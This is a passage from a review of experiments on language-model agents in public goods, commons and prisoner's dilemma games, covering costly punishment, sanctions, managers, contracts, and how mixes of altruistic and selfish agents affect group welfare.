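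Punishment could also help these agents less than it helps people, because much of its benefit in human groups comes from preventing a decline in contributions. Without punishment, the contributions of Herrmann and colleagues' players in St Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, sampling temperature, numerical precision, training stage and framing, and none reproduced this decline. For every model size, contributions rose on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Still, final contributions of 8 to 16 tokens out of 20 left room for improvement.

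Teo cautions that the agents may have punished more than the data show, because the models answered in free text and the program recorded no punishment whenever it could not find a number in an answer. Teo expects this to matter less for the measures of targeting and retaliation. The targeting pattern also changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, so Teo treats it as a secondary finding that needs replication.

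To test the wording, Teo called the same sanction a "deduction" (the wording behind the figures in the table above), a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, and Teo infers that the sanction's cost, not its name, made the models contribute less. But the name still had a large effect. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions were 5.9 tokens under "points" and 10.7 under "punishment", a wider gap than between playing with and without sanctions. Under "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without sanctions. The small loss from sanctions may therefore depend on the prompt, but the absence of anything like the human gain is a firm result.

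A study of more models found similar results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models, none with more than about 32 billion parameters, in games that included this one. Among the nine that allowed a comparison, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. The median model bought punishment in 97 per cent of its runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on it. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. The spending figures don't show whom the agents punished, but indiscriminate punishment would produce a pattern like this.

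### Choosing a group that allows sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a productivity of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, each member saw the others' contributions and could then spend up to 20 extra tokens punishing or rewarding them. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1.

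| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in late rounds | 1.66 | near 0% in late rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
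| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Rewards can partly deter free-riding, since an agent that expects a reward for contributing would lose it by free-riding. But unlike punishment, they don't reduce the free-rider's earnings.

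Agents running Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had hardly anyone to punish, because none of them ever contributed as little as 5 tokens. The experiment therefore can't show how GPT-4o would have treated a free-rider. Most free-riders were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Agents running o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them, and their contributions fell to zero. One of them explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

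The high-reasoning version of o3-mini punished most relative to rewards, and its groups did worst. In this game, each agent earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have earned each agent about 47.5, but the agents earned only 37. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed most of the missing 10. These agents would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished.

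That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested all the models between January and March 2025, and later reasoning models may behave differently. The experiment does show that a model can punish others and still make the group poorer.

### Paying to punish unfairness towards others

The clearest test of whether agents will give up points to punish comes from a different game, in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). One player divides 30 points between itself and another player. An observer with 10 points of its own can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer meets a new pair every time, so it cannot gain by changing how a player behaves later.

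Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with the same number of agents for each of four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved almost as if they followed a rule, punishing far more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal split, but hardly any more at 20 to 10 than at 16 to 14. The price influenced them less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models responded more to the price than the other two did and came closer to human behaviour.

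These agents punished the right player, but the game made that easy because only one player could be at fault and the observer could not reward anyone. In a public goods game, an agent has to compare several contributions and decide which are low enough to punish.

How much the models punished also depended on the prompt. Liu and colleagues normally asked each agent to rate its feelings about the division before it decided, and the models punished less when they left this question out. They conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions, but the question may instead have drawn attention to the unfairness. Each agent also received the age, gender and personality scores of one of the human participants, so the results describe models playing particular people. The stakes were low for both groups, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan to the people and was only a number in the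 prompt for the models.

The players who divided the points were simulated, so the study offers no evidence on whether punishment would have made them fairer.

### A manager who can punish

In many organisations one person has the job of punishing. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, with groups of five agents and a productivity of 1.6. The manager, who also plays, sees every contribution, while the workers see only the total. In each round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on reward, all from its own earnings. Each token lowers or raises a worker's payoff by 3.

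Without a manager, agents running Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases and those running Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, the figures rose to 100 per cent for Grok and 56 to 76 per cent for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues describe this as enforcement rescuing defectors. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and the groups without one could not. They ran another experiment that separates the two changes:

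| | No manager, no messages | Messages only | Manager and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5–16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages account for nearly all of the increase. The lower figure for Grok in the first column comes from a second set of runs under the same conditions, and other models varied far more between the two sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, contributed in 96 per cent of cases in one set and 55.5 per cent in the other, so the remaining 5 points for Grok mean little. The percentages also count any contribution above zero, however small. In the groups with messages but no manager, Qwen contributed an average of only 5.7 of its 20 tokens.

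Groups that mixed five different models provide better evidence for an effect of the manager, because their agents could exchange messages whether or not they had one. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate fell to between 80 and 90 per cent in every mix that included Qwen, and stayed at 99.5 per cent in the mix that did not. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can restrain one defector but not two. Four Claude agents did keep a single Qwen agent contributing, but the mix without Grok also had Qwen as its only defector, and the contribution rate in that mix fell to 85.5 per cent. Each group without a manager played only two games.

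It is also unclear whether managers needed to punish anyone. When Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running one model in charge of four workers running another, the workers contributed in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, and the results list no punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as it is among Herold's punishers once everyone helps. The manager's messages and its own contributions could also have kept the workers contributing.

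### Rules about punishment

Agents could also agree in advance to punish free-riders. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let six agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds. In one of their three games, a public goods game with a productivity of 1.5, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. Across 30 runs, ten of which used this game, the agents proposed penalties, such as 5 per cent for contributing less than a set amount, but never proposed that individual agents pay to punish others.

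The game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, which gave the agents a special reason to avoid the expense of punishing. Paying to punish moved an agent closer to elimination, unless it fined a close rival.

Niranjani and colleagues also used an automated search to find good rules to impose on the agents. The two main rules it found for the public goods game were to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token on punishing anyone who doesn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines contributions, survival and free-riding, against 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to punishment. However, there is nobody to punish when all the agents obey the rule to contribute everything, so that rule may account for most of the improvement.

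The imposed rules failed when productivity changed to 0.75. At that level, every contribution destroys value, so agents should keep their tokens. The rules still required them to contribute and to punish those who refused, and groups with these rules scored worse than groups with none. As in Herold's model, punishment can enforce behaviour that harms the group as easily as behaviour that helps it.

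### Current models

The experiments on costly punishment used small or older language models. The models in Teo's and Bin Tareaf's experiments have at most about 32 billion parameters, and the larger models tested elsewhere mostly date from 2025 or earlier. Seyedin and colleagues included one of the most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is not yet known how current frontier models would use a costly fine in a public goods game.

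More recent models do retaliate by withholding cooperation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol as customers and suppliers that sign contracts with each other. When a partner broke the contract immediately, the models broke it too in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the relevant games. Some also exploited partners that kept to the contract. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol broke contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games.

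Other results vary widely between models. In the two-player game of *From Apology to Action* (2026), Mistral agents defected in 98 per cent of cases after their partner had exploited them, compared with 65 per cent for Gemini, 47 per cent for Claude and 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some agents described defecting as the cooperative choice, so some of the apparent retaliation may have been a mistake.

Retaliation of this kind is reciprocity. Unlike imposing a fine, it usually saves the agent money, but in a public goods game it would also hurt everyone who contributed.

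Of the three steps in the human pattern, willingness to punish at one's own expense is the best established in AI agents. Many language models readily give up some of their payoff to punish others, sometimes at rates that deter people, although they tend to prefer rewarding when they can. They choose the right target when only one player could be at fault, but small models in a public goods game often fine contributors. The evidence is weakest on whether punishment then raises cooperation. Reinforcement learners contribute more when a fine reliably reaches free-riders, but in both of the 2026 methods a designer wrote the rule that imposes it. The envious agents in Harvest come closer to the human pattern. They learned to give up reward to fine agents that took too many apples, which kept the apples growing, though a designer had given them the envy. Results for language models conflict. The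 option to punish brought no gain in Teo's experiment, but *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher when they could spend resources to punish. Mixed groups with a manager also cooperated more, but the manager may never have punished anyone. For now, the evidence that punishment protects cooperation is strongest in agent pools where a developer or operator supplies either the punishment or the motive for it.

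## Mixed pools of altruistic and selfish language-model agents

In the copying models, altruistic agents can survive in a mixed pool and make the whole pool more cooperative. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether this holds for language models in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They simulated the same fishing village twice, first with simple agents that copy whoever does well and then with language models that read about one another and adapt in context.

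### One lake for both kinds of agent

Ten agents fish from a lake that can hold 300 fish. In each round, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch also depends on how many fish there are:

catch = efficiency × effort × fish in the lake.

The remaining fish then reproduce:

new fish = g × remaining fish × (1 − remaining fish / 300),

where g is the growth rate. The lake replaces the most fish when it is half full. With 150 fish left, it produces 45 new ones in the rich version (g = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh version (g = 0.2), which is 4.5 or 1.5 per agent.

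Each agent also eats a fixed amount per round and dies if its savings fall below zero, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much. Gupta and colleagues measured how many rounds passed before the fish ran out or the first agent starved.

The agents vote every round on a catch limit for each agent. Among the copying agents, the median proposal becomes the limit. An agent sometimes inspects another at random and may fine it 10 if it caught more than the limit. Each agent also compares its wealth with that of another randomly chosen agent and copies that agent's effort, watchfulness and preferred limit with a probability set by the Fermi rule.

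The language models do all this in words. They propose policies and vote for one, read what some of the others did and earned, and choose whom to fine. They can learn from successful agents, but they don't have to copy them.

### What happened when agents copied

The copying altruists started with an effort of 0.2 to 0.5 and a preferred limit of 4 to 8 fish, and the selfish agents with an effort of 0.7 to 1 and a preferred limit of 10 to 14. Gupta and colleagues tested populations of all altruists, all selfish agents, and half of each, with 100 runs per condition. Altruistic populations lasted longest in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, they sometimes fished too little to feed themselves, so selfish populations outlasted them, and mixed populations did best.

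Gupta and colleagues explain that a mixed population starts with more varied strategies, so agents find a good one sooner by copying. The vote may also have helped. If agents propose their own preferred limits, the first vote sets a limit of about 9 fish in a mixed population and about 12 in an all-selfish one. A limit of 9 is below what every selfish agent considers acceptable.

Without fines, copying would favour heavy fishing, because all the agents share one lake and those who put in more effort catch more. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after round 15, cooperation collapsed sooner, as the third claim predicts. It is less clear who did the punishing, because the paper's text describes altruists as more willing to punish, but its parameter list gives them at most a 10 per cent chance of fining a violator and selfish agents at least 40 per cent. The list also sets the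 cost of punishing at zero, which removes the second-order problem. If the list is right, mixed populations may have done well partly because selfish agents punished violators without any loss to themselves.

In the rich lake, mixed populations outlasted selfish ones, which supports the second claim. Gupta and colleagues report how long populations lasted but not which strategies remained in them, so the result doesn't test coexistence.

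### What happened with language models

Gupta and colleagues gave each language-model agent a sentence in place of the numbers. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The team tested seven models in both lakes with the same three mixes, ran each combination ten times, and stopped every run after 50 rounds.

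In the harsh lake, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, as with copying agents. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions. In the rich lake, mixed groups were not consistently the best. Smaller models often lasted longest when all of them were selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually failed around round 30 whatever the mix.

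The choice of model affected survival far more than the share of altruists did. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival and the share of altruists for 2 per cent. In the harsh lake, the share of altruists had no significant overall effect, although its effect differed between models.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixing helped less because language models don't copy strategies outright, so their behaviour sticks to the norm they started with. This can be only part of the explanation. In their examples from the rich lake, GPT-4o groups and DeepSeek-R1 groups both began by recommending full effort but later settled on about 0.6, DeepSeek-R1 by round 10 and GPT-4o by round 30. The groups' final norms also differed much more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts. The agents seem to have returned to the underlying model's default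 behaviour at least as much as they followed their instructions.

### A shared rule mattered more than learning from peers

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about peers, or both, in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The average across all versions was 21.0 rounds. They don't give an average for the full version, but it must have been about 23 if each version had the same number of runs, as their statistics imply.

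| What agents had | Mean survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learning from peers only | 17.6 |
| A voted norm only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Learning from peers added little without a shared norm, and groups with a norm lasted longer when they could not learn from peers. Selfish groups with a norm and no peer learning averaged 38.2 rounds, while altruistic and mixed groups under the same conditions averaged about 21.5. Gupta and colleagues think that selfish agents that can see who is doing well may imitate short-term winners. A norm alone was not enough for GPT-4o groups, which averaged only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

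These averages combine small samples of ten runs per condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The altruism also comes only from one sentence in a prompt. An earlier experiment with models of that period, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, shows how strongly such a sentence can affect behaviour. In its three-player public goods game, agents told to be selfish contributed in about 2 per cent of cases or fewer. Among agents told to be cooperative, some kept contributing to the end while others stopped.

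### Altruism or patience?

Some of the altruistic sentences in the fishery would suit a selfish agent that plans ahead. One tells the agent to put long-term sustainability before short-term gain, which would also protect a selfish agent's future catch. So when altruistic groups last longer, the reason may be patience rather than concern for others.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a case where patience would have been enough. Four copies of one model act as households that share an energy reserve, which regrows by the same kind of formula as the fish. Each household has to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. They can't communicate or see each other's withdrawals.

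Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each night. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could regrow by at least that much. When it could regrow by only 9.2 kilowatt-hours, 29 of 30 groups practically emptied it at some point in the 24 rounds. They could have kept it going if each household had cut its night-time use by only about 5 per cent.

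Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that perfectly self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but at 90 per cent would deplete it about as badly as the language models did. The models may therefore have failed because they gave too little weight to future rounds or predicted the reserve's regrowth poorly, and giving them a preference for the other households' welfare might not have fixed either problem. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models.

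### One uncooperative agent among four

The energy groups contained only one kind of agent. Researchers have used GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, to see what a single uncooperative agent does to a group. Its agents discuss how to use a shared resource, such as a fishery, and then decide how much to take. Most of the groups that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to preserve the resource. Agents did better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, which again suggests that part of the difficulty was a lack of foresight.

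Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim with newer models and made one agent in each group of four uncooperative. A separate program planned that agent's moves and messages and revised the plan after every turn. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour, including plain greed, broken promises, threats and panic buying.

When all four agents cooperated, groups of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini preserved the resource for the full 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, they lasted 6.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. Groups of Llama 3.1 405B dropped from 10 rounds to 3.5. Weaker models lasted fewer rounds to begin with, so they had less room to drop, and groups of Mistral-7B lasted one round either way. Greedy agents and agents that rushed to take their share first did the most damage, while an agent that harmed others only after they had overused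 the resource did the least.

The uncooperative agent probably lost out as well. Each agent collected 120 units in cooperative GPT-5-mini groups, but the average fell to 55 in groups with an uncooperative agent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.2 for these mixed groups, which in a group of four means that no agent took more than about 45 per cent of the total, or 99 units. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different runs. Still, it suggests an important difference from the standard public goods game, since the free-rider here destroys a resource that it also depends on.

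A selfish agent that foresaw this would hold back, but one following a fixed instruction to take as much as it can won't, and the other three agents evidently failed to contain it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave only the uncooperative agent a planner, so the agents were unevenly matched. Testing whether ordinary agents adjust to their partners at all requires a simpler game.

### Contributions that hardly respond to the stakes

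*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out all their savings with a known probability (the risk). Splitting the target equally takes 20 units from each player and leaves each with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − risk), so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is above one half.

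Groups of people who played a version of this game reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Most of the language models contributed about 20 units at any risk above zero. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody.

Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, and described the game in more neutral language. The neutral language alone made little difference.

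| Model | Units contributed at zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

An other-regarding preference cannot explain the contributions in the first column, since nobody gains from them at zero risk. The agents probably contributed their share out of habit. When the goal was stated, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Strong caution could explain why Claude and Gemini still contributed 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent, but not why Grok's groups kept contributing long after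 they had reached the target.

When Huynh and colleagues asked which choice earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same.

Teo's smaller models also kept their contributions up over time, whereas people's decline. But in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, contributions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large fell over ten rounds, much as people's do. These models also contributed more when productivity was higher. How an agent responds to incentives seems to depend on the model, the game and the prompt, so one game is a poor basis for predicting how it will behave in a pool.

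### How agents respond to their partners

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model beside five programmed players. A conditional cooperator would contribute more beside players who always gave 4 units than beside players who always gave nothing. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly did so, contributing 15 units beside the generous players and 8 beside the free-riders. Qwen did the reverse, contributing about 20 units beside generous players and 30 beside free-riders. Gemini contributed its usual 2 units per round until the outcome was certain and then stopped.

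Contributing little alongside generous players can be sensible, because they reach the target by themselves. Contributions made after the outcome was certain are clearer evidence of poor adjustment, and Qwen and Grok wasted between 8 and 16 units per game this way. However, the agents did respond more to their partners than to the risk. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for at least 69 per cent of the variation in contributions and the risk for at most 5 per cent.

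Mixed groups failed in ways that groups of a single model did not. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their shares and nothing extra to cover Qwen's shortfall. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed a little or a lot more than necessary, so they could cover the same shortfall. One Grok agent was also enough for a group with five Qwen agents to reach the target in most games.

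Grok's generosity, though, led most other models to contribute less as the number of Grok agents in a group rose. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Groks contributed only 10.5 units. An unconditional contributor can thus save a group that would otherwise fall short, but it can also lose out to partners that would have contributed their share anyway.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that imitated higher earners. In a population of six playing as a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90 per cent, these groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 split into random groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The copying models showed the same contrast between one group and many.

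### Steadfast cooperators help where others reciprocate

In the mixed groups above, generosity came from the model itself. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used instructions to introduce it. They formed societies of five copies of one model, in which every pair played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and then everyone played again without knowing who was who. In some societies, two of the five were instructed to be steadfast, which meant they should keep cooperating by default, retaliate only briefly after a defection, and not defect just because the game was about to end. The other three, the "rational players", had to maximise their own total score.

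Jung and colleagues compared these three with agents in a society without steadfast cooperators. On average, the rational players cooperated 9 percentage points more among reasoning models and 10 points less among ordinary instruction-tuned models.

A separate test in the same work suggests why. Jung and colleagues gauged how strongly each model reciprocates by measuring how much less it cooperated after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

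| Model | Type | Drop in cooperation after exploitation (points) | Effect of steadfast cooperators on the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 93 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Reasoning | 47 | +11.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Instruction-tuned | 14 | −8.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Reasoning | 9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Instruction-tuned | −28 | −11.5 |

The two models that reciprocated most also responded best to steadfast cooperators. Olmo, a reasoning model, hardly reciprocated, and steadfast cooperators made almost no difference to it. Llama cooperated more after a partner had exploited it, and less when cooperative partners were common. Results from five small models can't confirm the pattern, but it makes sense, because an agent that reciprocates will return a steadfast partner's cooperation, while one that doesn't can exploit that partner more easily.

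Reciprocity also depended on how the agent interpreted its goal. Qwen often calculated that defecting earned more in the current round, without accounting for later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, Qwen distinguished much more sharply between generous and exploitative partners, but Llama did not improve.

In every model, the steadfast agents cooperated less in mixed pools than in societies where all five agents had the same instructions, by between 4 and 24 points. They may still have been following their instructions, which allowed brief retaliation. Even so, testing copies of one agent together can overstate how much it will cooperate in a mixed pool. Jung and colleagues studied only games between pairs, so their results may not carry over to games with a common pot.

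### Changing the rules instead of the agents

If dispositions set by a prompt are this unreliable, a designer might do better to leave agents selfish and make cooperation worthwhile for them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told every agent to maximise its own points in four games, including a three-player public goods game with a productivity of 1.5.

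They tried four kinds of rule:

- Under repetition, agents keep playing with the same partners, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- Under reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see what those partners did before.
- A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that lets it, following a plan that everyone knows. In the public goods game, it could contribute if all three agents have signed up and free-ride otherwise.
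- A contract makes agents pay one another depending on what they do.

A contract in the public goods game might require a free-rider to pay 0.3 to each of the other two players. Contributing costs 1 and returns 0.5 to the contributor, so a free-rider saves 0.5 but pays 0.6 in total. If everyone contributes, nobody pays anything under the contract. The payment works like a fine, except that it goes to the other players and nobody spends anything to impose it.

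The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
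| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of past partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these rules, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, whereas the agents in the collective-risk game contributed even when it was pointless. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a selfish goal, while the original prompt for the collective-risk game stated no goal. The games and models also differ, so the instruction may not fully explain the difference in behavior.

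Without repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection reduced cooperation because it removed the more cooperative models. With any of these rules, selection removed the models that handled the rule badly, and cooperation became almost complete. Cooperation in those pools did not depend on altruistic agents to protect it from selfish ones.

Reputation is the rule that best fits an open service, where agents mostly meet strangers, but it worked worst, and more information made it even worse. Agents punished defection, defecting in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against partners that had just defected. But they did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

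The agents' written reasoning fits this picture, since they explained most decisions by their own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition but never under reputation, and almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality. Written reasons may not be the real causes of a decision, but these show little sign of the preferences that drive cooperation in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

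A good contract makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. Somebody also has to observe what agents do and enforce the payments. All the groups had two or three members, and getting hundreds of assistants with different owners to accept one contract would be much harder. An operator could avoid the vote by making the terms a condition of using the service.

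A contract also works only on agents that respond to incentives. Even with a contract, an assistant that behaved as Grok did in the collective-risk game would keep contributing more than needed, and one that behaved like Qwen might still skip the last contribution. Groups with such members need some margin for error in their targets as well as good incentives. Willis and colleagues study on a larger scale how the make-up of a group affects the outcome.

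## When users copy the agents that earn most

Even if assistants have fixed dispositions and never copy others, their users can switch to whatever model and instructions work better for other users. In Willis and colleagues' simulation of this switching, users don't pass on an assistant's detailed strategy, because they usually don't know it.

In this kind of copying, each user compares only what the two assistants earned for their respective users, so it lacks the feature that protected contributors in Wang and Szolnoki's four-type model. As in Herold's model, caring about the group affects how an agent plays, but only payoffs determine whether that concern spreads.

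### Strategies written under collective and selfish instructions

Willis and colleagues asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. Half of the requests asked for a collective strategy (described as "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial") and half for a selfish one (described as "selfish", "individualistic", "opportunistic" or "self-interested"). The models described each strategy in words and then turned the description into a program. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. The finished programs run without calling a model, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents.

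Every game lasts 20 rounds, and an agent learns only how many others cooperated in the round before.

- In the public goods game, productivity is 2 whatever the group size. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only 3 per cent of it in a group of 64.
- In the threshold game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group pays 1.
- In the stock game, each agent takes either a single or a double share of a stock that regrows from what is left. If everyone takes a double share in the same round, nothing is left.

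Willis and colleagues tested each program against every possible sequence of co-players' contributions in a four-player, seven-round game. The table shows the programs' cooperation rates, first under collective instructions and then under selfish ones.

| Model | Public goods game | Threshold game | Stock game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
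| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

Instructions to be altruistic mostly produced conditional cooperators. Claude's most typical collective program for the public goods game contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others do. Below that level, it contributes less often as fewer others contribute, down to a quarter of the time when nobody else does. GPT's typical collective program stops contributing altogether once fewer than half of the group contribute, and resumes only if contributions recover.

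GPT's typical selfish program starts by free-riding and permanently stops contributing after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. A group of these programs never contributes. Gemini's selfish programs were more likely than the others to contribute in the first round, and this mattered a great deal.

### How welfare falls as the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues next took collective and selfish programs written by the same model and mixed them in every proportion. They measured welfare on a scale from a group's lowest possible total payoff (0 per cent) to its highest (100 per cent).

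In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to around 40 per cent. GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the worst possible result, in which nobody ever contributes. Gemini groups did well even when every program was selfish, because enough programs contributed in the first round for the others to reciprocate.

In the threshold game, groups did best when about half of the programs were collective, because only half of the group needs to contribute and anything beyond that is wasted. Claude groups could manage with about 40 per cent, GPT groups with 45 and Gemini groups with 50.

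In the stock game, groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mix of collective and selfish programs. But in groups of 64, even all-collective Gemini groups reached only half of the possible welfare, which a developer testing only small groups would have missed. Claude and GPT groups kept welfare high at every size when all the programs were collective, but did worse as groups got larger when most were selfish.

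### What 512 users end up with

These mixtures were fixed, but in the last experiment they change as users copy one another. The 512 users start with different models and attitudes, and their assistants play in random groups of four or 64. After four games, each user looks at one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Each simulation repeats this for 2,000 generations.

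The bias in each decision is small, but it adds up over many generations. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and set the noise parameter κ to 1. Suppose one assistant always contributes and another never does, and each is in a group of 64 with the same number of contributors. The contributor's user then switches with a probability of 58 per cent, and the free-rider's user with a probability of 42 per cent. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

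| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Threshold | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
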